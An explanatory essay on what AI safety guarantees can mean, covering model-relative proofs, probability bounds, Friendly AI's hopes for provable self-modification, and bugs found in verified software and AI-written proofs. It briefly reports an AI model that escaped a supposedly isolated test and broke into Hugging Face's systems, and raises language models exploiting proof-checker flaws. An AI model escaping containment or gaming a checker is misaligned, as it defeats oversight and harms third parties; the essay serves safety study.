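# AI safety guarantees, from mathematical proof to numerical bounds on harm

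## What can it mean to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it only with a small probability, together with an argument from which the statement follows. Engineers already make such arguments for aircraft controllers and computer chips. Some researchers also want them for highly capable AI, where a single failure could be too serious to learn from. Two programmes have made guarantees a central aim. Friendly AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky began around 2000, set out to design a self-improving AI that reliably stays benevolent, and its writers looked to mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the second programme, guaranteed-safe AI, which also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm, calculated from a mathematical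 description of the world.

Both programmes rest on a few ideas from logic and probability, which can be explained using the example of a delivery robot that must not hit people. Such robots already share pavements with pedestrians. A woman in Tempe, Arizona, has sued Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its food delivery robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working in a university parking garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026).

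### What a proof is about

A formal proof starts from stated assumptions, and every later step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The rules are mechanical, so a computer can check a proof without understanding its subject. The part of the software that checks proofs is usually very small, as *Trusting Computations* (2012) points out, so people can inspect it closely enough to trust it.

A proof about a robot also needs a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a world model, a mathematical description of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings. "Do not hit people" becomes a specification only once somebody defines "hit" and "people" mathematically. The builders might treat the robot and each person as points on a plane and define a hit as a distance of zero between them. They also have to write down how hard the robot can brake,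 how often it makes a decision and how fast people move. They can then try to prove that every course of events the model allows satisfies the specification.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for wheeled robots. One of their specifications, passive safety, requires that the robot's distance from every obstacle stays above zero for as long as the robot is moving. Obstacles in the model may move however they like, up to a known top speed V. A robot with speed v and braking power b needs a time of v/b and a distance of v²/2b to stop, and in that time a person can come closer by at most V·v/b. A moving robot must therefore always keep a gap larger than

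v²/2b + V·v/b.

The proof is by induction over the robot's decisions. The robot starts at rest, where the condition does not apply. At each decision it may accelerate only if the gap will still be large enough at the next decision. Otherwise it brakes, which preserves the condition because the required gap shrinks at least as fast as the actual gap. So the condition always holds, and the gap is above zero whenever the robot is moving. For a robot that travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and meets nobody moving faster than 2 metres per second, the required gap is 3 metres.

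Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with a theorem prover and concluded that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". A child running at 5 metres per second falls outside that model. The robot takes one second to stop, during which the child covers 5 metres, and the safe gap would have been 6 metres. The proof contains no errors, but it applies only to streets without running children.

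Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with a specification when both are written in terms of the same model. It doesn't establish how the model relates to the world, and Smith wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Some critics have gone further and called program verification impossible in principle, since programs run on physical machines. Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that physicists also prove theorems only about models, and their predictions are often excellent. Paulson thinks the criticism works only against people who believe a proof makes testing unnecessary. That seems right, but Smith's point still holds. A proof is model-relative, meaning that it is true inside the world model and true of the world only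 as far as the model is right.

### Three guarantees for one robot

With these terms, we can state three different guarantees that people might have in mind when they call the robot safe.

- **Model proof:** in the world model, the robot never hits a person.
- **Model bound:** in the world model, the robot hits a person during a delivery with probability at most one in a million.
- **Real-world bound:** the real robot, on real streets, hits a person during a delivery with probability at most one in a million.

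Within a single model, the model proof is a stronger claim than a numerical bound because it puts the probability of failure at zero rather than, say, below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues treat it as a special case in which a verifier, their name for the procedure that proves or estimates how far a system meets its specification, has shown that the probability of failure is zero relative to the world model. A numerical bound may be the better choice because failure is impossible only in a model that leaves out everything that could go wrong. Real cameras, for example, sometimes miss people. Once the builders include that fact in the model, collisions become possible there and the model proof no longer holds.

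A model bound may still be possible. Suppose that the robot has a camera and a radar, and that each misses a person in at most one delivery in a thousand. If the two sensors fail independently, both fail in the same delivery at most once in a million deliveries. The braking argument applies whenever at least one sensor detects the person, so the model bound follows, but it requires new assumptions about the two miss rates and about independence. The independence assumption matters most, because if heavy snow blinds both sensors together, joint failures could happen as often as once in a thousand deliveries, a thousand times the stated figure.

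Extending the bound from the model to the real world requires a different kind of assumption, about how well the model matches the street. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) formalize this step in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*. If the model satisfies an "abstract" guarantee and the assumptions linking the model to the machine and its surroundings hold, then the real machine satisfies an "operational" guarantee. They collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on physical systems under computer control. The papers were often vague about their assumptions on sensing and perception, and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks. A guarantee for a robot that detects pedestrians with a neural network depends most on these assumptions.

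Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation of how closely the model must match reality. Suppose a proof shows that the robot meets its specification in the model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the real robot meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes about 10,000 in a 17-minute delivery. If ε is one in a million, the calculation allows for a failure in about one delivery in a hundred. To reach the real-world bound this way, ε would have to be about one in ten billion. Reasoning inside the model can't establish that number, because it concerns the model's own errors.

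The builders could also test the robot without relying on the model, by counting collisions. A robot that exceeded the real-world bound would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing three million deliveries without a collision, so a collision-free record of about that length would be fair evidence that the robot meets the bound. But that evidence would apply only while conditions on the streets stayed the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Some systems cannot be tested this way at all. Smith was writing about missile defence software, which nobody could test in the war it was meant for.

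### Prior, posterior and upper bound

A figure like "one delivery in a thousand" could come from Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a list of rival theories and gives each a probability before the data arrive. These starting probabilities are the prior. Each theory's probability then rises or falls according to how strongly the theory predicted the data, and the resulting probabilities are the posterior.

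Suppose the builders consider two theories about their camera. Either it is good and misses somebody in one delivery in a thousand, or it is poor and misses somebody in one delivery in a hundred. They initially treat the two theories as equally likely. They then run 500 test deliveries, and the camera misses nobody. This would happen about 61 percent of the time with a good camera and about 0.7 percent of the time with a poor one, so the posterior probability that the camera is good is roughly 99 percent.

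An upper bound is a number that a quantity does not exceed. The best estimate of the camera's chance of a miss, averaged over the posterior, is about 1.1 in a thousand. But a bound that holds whichever theory is true has to allow for the poor camera, so it is one in a hundred. If the radar's figure stays the same, the robot's model bound then loosens from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. A harm bound of 1 is vacuous, meaning true but useless, because every probability is at most 1.

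The posterior also covers only the theories the builders listed. Suppose the camera works well by day but misses nearly everyone at night, and the builders tested it by day. Neither of their theories describes such a camera, and a theory that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the tests show. More daytime tests would only make the builders more confident in the wrong answer.

### Four places where a guarantee can fail

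A robot with a safety guarantee on paper can still be unsafe if people get the specification, the world model, the reasoning or the implementation wrong.

*Specification.* A robot can meet its specification and still cause harm. On 26 October 2026 a Starship delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A city bus braked sharply and collided with it, standing passengers fell, and the transport company counted up to nine injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The robot hit no one, so it would have met the specification "never hits a person". Mitsch and colleagues saw a related weakness in passive safety, which permits a robot to stop where others cannot avoid it. Their stricter version makes the robot leave others room to brake. A better specification can therefore require more of the world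 model, which in this case must include how hard others can brake and how quickly they react.

*World model.* In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Smith recounts that the designers had not allowed for the moon, which had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, since the same designers would have written the model behind the proof. An AI test failed in a similar way in July 2026. The OpenAI model being tested was supposed to have no route to the internet, but it found a previously unknown flaw in the surrounding software, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, trace the breach partly to the assumption that the test environment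 was isolated.

The reasoning behind a guarantee may be faulty, so that the conclusion does not follow. A human reader can miss an error in a proof, and a proof checker with a bug can accept an invalid one. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes a more likely mistake: most provers let users temporarily mark a statement as true, and a user may forget to prove it later. A numerical bound on harm can suffer from the same mistakes, as well as errors in the probability calculation.

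A safety proof may not hold for the system as implemented. Suppose a robot's processor stores whole numbers in 16 bits, with 32,767 as the largest, and measures speed in centimetres per second. The formula for the safe gap squares the speed, so at 2 metres per second it gives 200², or 40,000. That is too large to store, and on many processors it wraps round to −25,536. The required gap is then negative, so the robot treats any distance as safe. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) presents a method for finding such defects by checking the same program once with idealised numbers and once with the device's own. Proofs can also depend on assumptions about hardware and low-level code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the famous correctness proof of this operating system kernel depends on the hardware working and on the correctness of some 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor and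 of the code that starts the system up.

The four overlap. For example, one could call the overflow a fault of the world model, since the model contained the wrong sort of arithmetic. The more important question is which of them mathematics can repair. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) sorts all doubts about a system's safety into doubts about reasoning and doubts about knowledge. He holds that computer-checked proof can largely remove the doubts about reasoning. The rest need human experience and insight. Evidence from aviation supports this. Rushby traces all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft to faulty system requirements or to a mismatch between the system requirements and the software requirements.

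Krentsel and colleagues argue that for systems in an open, changing world, nobody can certify that the specification or the model is complete. People can recognise a bad outcome more easily than they can write a rule that forbids it, and anyone who enlarges a model must still ask whether the larger one is complete. They allow an exception for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, because one can state exactly what is wanted for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The specification and the model are then complete for the sums, but not for the circuit's timing, power use or heat tolerance. A delivery robot is much harder to specify and model completely than an adder, and a highly capable AI system is harder still.

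Replacing "never" with a bound such as "at most one in a million" lets builders who are unsure which of several world models is right raise the number to account for their uncertainty. It does not correct a wrong specification or add something the model left out, such as a running child. Did moving from proofs about a model to numerical bounds about a model bring the field any closer to a bound that holds in the real world?

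## What did Friendly AI writers expect from proof, and what did they concede?

Yudkowsky's first long account of Friendly AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), relied on correcting mistakes and gave proof little importance. It used the term for AI systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. The definition covered systems that improve themselves far beyond the human level, so the design could not depend on the AI staying less intelligent than people or believing something false.

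In an early passage, before discussing trade-offs, Yudkowsky described what a perfect system would be like. Perfect software would run on an unreliable 286, a 1980s PC processor, and its designers would be certain that it was perfectly reliable. A perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk and causes no anxiety in the programmers". A footnote adds that a programmer who really felt no anxiety would be very far from perfect, and Yudkowsky soon told readers that he was no longer discussing perfection.

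The design in *Creating Friendly AI* assumes that programmers make mistakes. The contents page lists sections on programmer affirmations, layered mistake detection and injunctions, but none on proof. According to a summary of the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a well-structured goal system can overcome its programmers' errors in its top-level goals, its structure and even the philosophy behind it. As a safeguard, the programmers could ask an AI that was about to improve itself very rapidly to wait while they caught up.

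By 2005 Yudkowsky was hoping for "provably correct rewrites" of an AI's code. The main reason was a piece of arithmetic about repeated risks.

### Why self-improvement seemed to need proof

A self-improving AI changes its own program, and the changed program then makes the next change. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most such systems would want to keep their goals. In the same way, Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. But an AI could still alter its goals by mistake, through a change that looks harmless, and the altered AI would not want to change them back.

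Suppose that each rewrite has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the goal, and that each is a fresh risk, independent of the others. The chance that the goal survives n rewrites is then

0.999ⁿ.

This falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 rewrites and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. The Friendly AI writers considered even longer series. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of a million code changes in a row, none of which could be allowed to have catastrophic effects, and Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* mentions a billion. For a 99 percent chance of getting through a million rewrites, each rewrite can have at most about a one in a hundred million chance of failing. To be 95 percent confident of that figure from testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million test rewrites without a failure.

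In a mailing-list comment of September 2005, Yudkowsky explained why proof seemed promising. If a logical system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, he argued, because "there are no independent sources of failure." Luke Muehlhauser later quoted the comment in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded as the Singularity Institute.

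A valid rule of inference stays valid however many times it is used. To trust a proof that a program never does a certain thing, it is enough that the proof system is consistent and strong enough to describe the program's runs. If the program did that thing, a record of the run would amount to a proof that it did, and the system would prove both the claim and its opposite.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw in the logic or in the software that checks the proofs. All the rewrites would share any such flaw, so if nothing else can go wrong, the goal has at least a 99 percent chance of surviving the whole series, whether it contains 10,000 rewrites or a billion. The 1 percent is invented, but with any fixed figure, the risk no longer grows with the number of rewrites.

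Yudkowsky (2007) returned to the idea of proof in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), using chip design as the practical model. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct beforehand. At the time, neither people nor computers could do this alone, because people would overlook mistakes in a proof of billions of steps and the search for a proof grew too fast for algorithms to handle. Engineers therefore chose the intermediate results, and a computer checked every step between them. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI rewriting its own code might both invent large designs and verify them with extreme reliability.

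On this plan the AI itself does most of the proving, which creates a logical difficulty. MIRI reported in August 2014 that its simplified models of self-modifying AI ran into paradoxes of self-reference, including one it called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI wants to approve a successor that acts only when it has proved the action safe. To rely on those future proofs, the AI must accept that whatever its own logic proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, blocks this because a logical system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI could trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but each later successor would need a weaker one still, which is a problem for a plan that involves a billion rewrites.

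The arithmetic also depends on assumptions that a critic can reject. If the chance of error shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more capable, the probability that its goal survives every rewrite need not fall towards zero. For example, if the first rewrite carries a risk of one in a thousand, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, the goal survives any number of rewrites with a probability of about 99.8 percent. Nobody knows whether real errors would shrink like this, and an AI that had already acquired slightly wrong goals would become better at preserving them. Errors also accumulate more slowly if somebody can find and undo them between rewrites, as the 2001 design intended.

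One question in Yudkowsky's late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson was whether people would have time to correct a drifting AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson doubted that a small team could get far ahead of the world by using its tools to improve its tools. Douglas Engelbart's group had tried something similar in the 1960s and produced the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly improvements feed back into the system making them, and that in an AI this could happen very quickly. If Hanson was right, people would get many chances to correct a drifting AI, and the case for proof would be weaker.

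### What they wanted to prove

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that proofs would give strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, given its knowledge, but expected no guarantees about the final outcome. Their example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell just by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but they might find that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

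They had two reasons for drawing the line there. First, a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, so a proof about code is a good guide to what the chip will do, while the outside world is far less predictable. Second, an AI that fails with one tactic can update its model of the world and try another, but a rewrite that damages its goals may leave it with no goal that would lead it to repair them.

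In the terms of the delivery robot example, this is a model proof whose world model covers little more than a chip. The narrow model makes the proof more credible but limits what it guarantees. Yudkowsky had defined Friendly AI in 2001 by its actions, but an AI with provably good motives can still cause harm out of ignorance, much as a well-meaning driver can hit a child who runs into the road.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that even the narrow guarantee was unachievable. In *Open Source AI*, he recounts a debate from September 2006 in which Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that the aim was only to prove that the AI keeps its friendly intentions as it evolves. Hibbard answered that intentions have to exist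 in some physical machine, so proving that they will last requires proving that the AI can maintain that machine.

Hibbard was right that any proof about code needs assumptions about hardware. The proofs of the seL4 operating system kernel depend on them too. Such proofs still have value, because a chip is much easier to describe accurately than a city or an economy. But the objection becomes stronger when the AI starts to act, because somebody might tamper with the chip, or the AI might move to hardware that its designers never modelled. If each new machine adds its own small, independent chance of failure, the total risk keeps growing, which proof was supposed to prevent.

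A proof that an AI's goals stay the same also does not show that the goals were good to begin with, and the same technique would protect an unfriendly AI's goals just as well as a Friendly AI's. Yudkowsky made this point in *What I Think, If Not Why*. In the default scenario he described, researchers with shallow insight build an AI whose values drift as it improves itself, until it becomes smart enough for guaranteed self-improvement and its values freeze forever.

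Choosing the right goals was therefore a separate problem, and the writers did not expect to solve it by listing values. Yudkowsky and colleagues observed that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. They suggested that an AI could learn human values by observing people and asking questions, or that it could do what people would have told it to do "if we knew everything you know". Nobody had expressed that phrase mathematically, so a proof could at most show that the AI would keep pursuing whatever goals its programmers had actually written.

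### What they conceded

Yudkowsky had already conceded in the 2005 comment that a proof is not certain, since the logic behind it could contain a contradiction that nobody has found. Gödel had shown in 1931 that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove it, but the same doubt then applies to the stronger system. Proof was still attractive because it replaced thousands of separate doubts with one shared doubt, about whether the underlying logic is consistent.

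Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, went further in October 2013, drawing on the limits of proof in cryptography. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme "provably secure" when they can show that breaking it would require solving a problem that they believe, but have not proved, to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. The formal requirements may also leave out something an attacker can do, and some published security proofs have contained errors. Muehlhauser applied the last two points to AI, writing that nobody can be 100 percent certain that a formal specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the formal reasoning contains no mistake. Friendliness also seemed to him much harder to specify than security or the safety of ordinary software, because that involves a great deal of philosophy, at which "humans are notoriously bad".

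MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because readers often took such proofs for complete guarantees. Muehlhauser also doubted that anyone would need to verify an entire AI. An early system might have several layers, with only the top layer of control designed to allow proofs about it. In its 2014 statement, MIRI described formal proofs about advanced AI as "especially strong probabilistic evidence". The proofs rest on uncertain assumptions, so their conclusions are uncertain too.

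An exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people interested in Friendly AI met, concerned how uncertain proofs of friendliness might be. One participant feared that a design would be proved safe and that the proof, or the formal definition of safety behind it, would then turn out to be wrong. The participant said this happened often in cryptography, even after decades of research, and that proving an AI friendly seemed harder still and would not allow decades to refine the methods. Another participant replied that proofs of ordinary algorithms did not seem to fail as often as proofs of security, and asked why friendliness should resemble cryptography.

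The first participant suggested two reasons for the difference. People can test an algorithm and discard it if it fails, so they make fewer attempts to prove something false. It is also easier to define correctness for an algorithm than security for a cryptographic system. Friendliness looked worse than security in both respects, and the second participant agreed. Neither gave failure rates, so the exchange establishes only a plausible ranking. But it does expose a weakness in the 2005 argument. A proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten only if both are about the right property, and a proof's length has no bearing on whether it is.

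### Who promised absolute proof?

Several critics understood the programme as a demand for complete proof. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, wrote in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) that Yudkowsky had described the problem as "provably Friendly AI". Goertzel preferred to ask how an AI could keep its initial goals while revising itself, which is close to what Yudkowsky and colleagues said they meant. The blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* doubts that anyone could formally prove that a superintelligent system would be friendly "everywhere and always". In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt also thought that friendliness probably could not be guaranteed, and looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely.

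Muehlhauser at first could not find a place where Yudkowsky had used the phrase "provably Friendly". A year later a reader pointed out several passages that came close, and Muehlhauser added them to his post. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the words. That December he called for a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", which he described as "the only way I can see" to hit a target narrow enough for Friendly AI. In context, "correct" and "noncatastrophic" describe the changes that an AI makes to itself, but a reader who saw the phrases alone could easily have taken them to describe everything the AI does.

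Other passages encouraged that reading. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from September 2008, Yudkowsky looked back on early plans to build an AI and concluded that the only safe response to such ignorance would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe". Legg objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and would probably not be the first to build a powerful AI. Another commenter went further than the post and argued that a robust solution would have to rest on proof down to the hardware, because otherwise an overflow error might raise the value the AI placed on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰.

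Yudkowsky set "zero risk" aside as an ideal in 2001 and denied in 2005 that certainty was the point of proof, years before most of the criticism, so the texts don't support the charge that Friendly AI writers promised certain safety. They did make a strong claim about what happens without proof. Muehlhauser summarized MIRI's message as the prediction that an AI its builders have proved correct "might work", while one they haven't "definitely won't work". Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, attacked a similar claim, that an advanced AI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably improve itself very rapidly and escape control. He found no clear argument for it in the institute's writings and had to reconstruct one. The best support for "definitely" is that small chances of error add up as an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, but this makes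 failure certain only if the errors are independent, their chances don't shrink fast enough, and they go uncorrected.

*Provably safe systems* (2023), which came later and from outside the Friendly AI programme, made a bolder promise. It calls mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool" for controlling advanced AI, on the grounds that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. It proposes formal models of physical, digital and even social systems, with guardrails that limit what an AI can do in them. Yudkowsky and colleagues had hoped for proofs about a program running on a chip, but had declined to guarantee how its actions would turn out among people.

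## How often do proofs and verified systems turn out to be wrong?

Nobody knows how often published proofs are wrong. The evidence consists of case histories, mathematicians' impressions and a few studies in which researchers looked for bugs in software with machine-checked proofs. It is better evidence of where errors occur than of how common they are.

### Mistakes in the reasoning

Even a short proof can contain a serious error. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. According to MIRI, the proof was only four pages long, and nobody had noticed the error.

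For mathematics as a whole, there are only anecdotes about how often proofs are wrong. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many of them. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews new mathematical papers, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Another mathematician guessed that only about 1 percent of papers were badly flawed. The two may have had different kinds of flaw in mind, but the gap between their estimates shows how little anyone has measured the error rate.

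Anecdotal evidence suggests that wrong proofs usually have true conclusions. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. The work took three years, and the only paper that could not be repaired was a supposed proof of a famous conjecture about infinite sets.

Flawed proofs in mathematics often have true conclusions. This would be good news for safety arguments, since a flawed proof that a system is safe does no harm if the system really is safe. But mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they already have good reasons to believe, and Gwern suspects that their intuition steers them towards true ones. Nobody has comparable experience with new kinds of AI. The OMS scheme was also new, and both its proof and its conclusion were wrong.

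### Valid proofs of too little

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme that had a valid security proof but also a serious weakness. The scheme uses a public number n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it as a number, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. To decrypt the message, the recipient has to find a square root of that remainder, which is easy for anyone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could find such roots without the primes could also factor n, which mathematicians believe is very hard when n is large.

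The proof works by turning a method for finding roots into a method for factoring. Take n = 77. An attacker picks the number 10, squares it and gets 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. Suppose the attacker asks for a root of 23 and receives 45. Then

45² − 10² = (45 − 10) × (45 + 10) = 35 × 55

is a multiple of 77, although neither 35 nor 55 is. So 35 must share a factor with 77, and the attacker finds 7. A root-finding method has no way of knowing which of the four numbers the attacker started from, so it gives a useful answer about half the time.

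Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon noticed that the attacker might not need such a method. An attacker who can trick the recipient into decrypting 23 and revealing the answer can follow the steps of Rabin's proof to break the scheme. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. Rabin's theorem remained true, but the specification covered only attackers who work from the public number and the encrypted messages they intercept.

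In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used error messages to break an early version of RSA encryption. A server would return an error if a decrypted message had the wrong format, so an attacker could send many altered copies of an intercepted message and learn a little about the original from each reply. This version of RSA had no security proof, but the attack showed that a specification for encryption has to cover error messages, which few people would have thought to include.

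Other attacks exploit what the world model leaves out. A computer uses power and gives off radiation while it decrypts a message, and MIRI notes that statistical analysis of either can sometimes break the encryption. Security proofs usually treat decryption as a mathematical function, so they leave out these physical effects. Cryptographers can add these side channels to their models once they know about them, but attackers may discover new ones before cryptographers do.

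### Bugs in verified software

Researchers can test software more systematically, by taking a program with a machine-checked proof and trying to make it fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test of three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data. The researchers read the code and specifications, disrupted the network and file system while the servers ran, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

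Researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in verified server systems and found 16. None was in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, which the proofs covered. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and mature systems without proofs had many bugs in theirs.

Eleven of the bugs were in the unproved code that connects the verified part of a system to the network and the disk. This code did not behave as the proofs assumed. Verdi's server treated each client request as if it had arrived all at once, so it crashed when only part of one had come in. Chapar's design assumed a reliable network, but real networks sometimes deliver a packet twice, and a repeated old update could then overwrite a newer one. Such bugs could count as failures of the implementation or of the world model, since the proofs assumed a more reliable network than the real one.

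Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to remove its protection against repeated requests, and the altered version still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. In a payment system, though, the omission could lead to a customer being charged twice.

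The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. One caused IronFleet's tools to approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, if the prover crashed. The prover did crash, because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

Three prototypes are too few to give a failure rate, but a study of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, found a similar pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared how the translated versions behaved. If one version behaved differently from the others, its compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without a warning.

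One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Six of its bugs were in the front end, the part that first processes the source code, which the proof did not then cover. Two others came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the fact that a certain field in an instruction holds only 16 bits. CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in that field, which does not fit. The next tool in the chain caught the error, which the proof could not have caught because it used a description of the processor without that limit.

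Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation stages of all the other compilers they tested, but found no such bugs in CompCert's. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time testing CompCert, the researchers could no longer find any cases where the development version produced wrong code. This is strong evidence that proof works for the parts of a program it covers.

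### What changed when AI began to write proofs

Verified systems were long rare because they took so much labor to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make verification far cheaper. Language models' mistakes matter less in this work because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

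In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced a project on the scale Kleppmann had in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and the work took a few weeks.

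The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data and check for crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Anthropic turned their expected outcomes into mathematical statements about the compiled code. Claude then proved for 239 test programs that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

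EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits of the proofs. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude also patched some bugs, so the guarantee may not cover older copies of the code. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, which need different compiled code. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

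Comparing the few weeks spent on the new proofs with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates how much less work verification now takes. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas the new proofs show mainly that programs don't crash, so they wouldn't catch an image library that drew every picture upside down. "Does not crash" is also unusually easy to specify, because nearly every program should satisfy it and the fuzz tests already defined it.

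A second project, described in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), verified the main code library of the messaging system Signal against a more demanding specification. Among other things, its AI agents proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, three times the length of seL4's C code. If those 26,000 lines contain a mistake, the proof may be about the wrong property or the wrong machine.

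### Can a prover fool the checker?

When an AI writes millions of lines of proof that no person will read, people have to rely on the program that checks the proof. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker, because people have verified the checker too. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is less confident. People discussing new proofs in Lean, a widely used proof language, now consider whether a language model might have exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. Many run new proofs through another tool, comparator, before accepting them.

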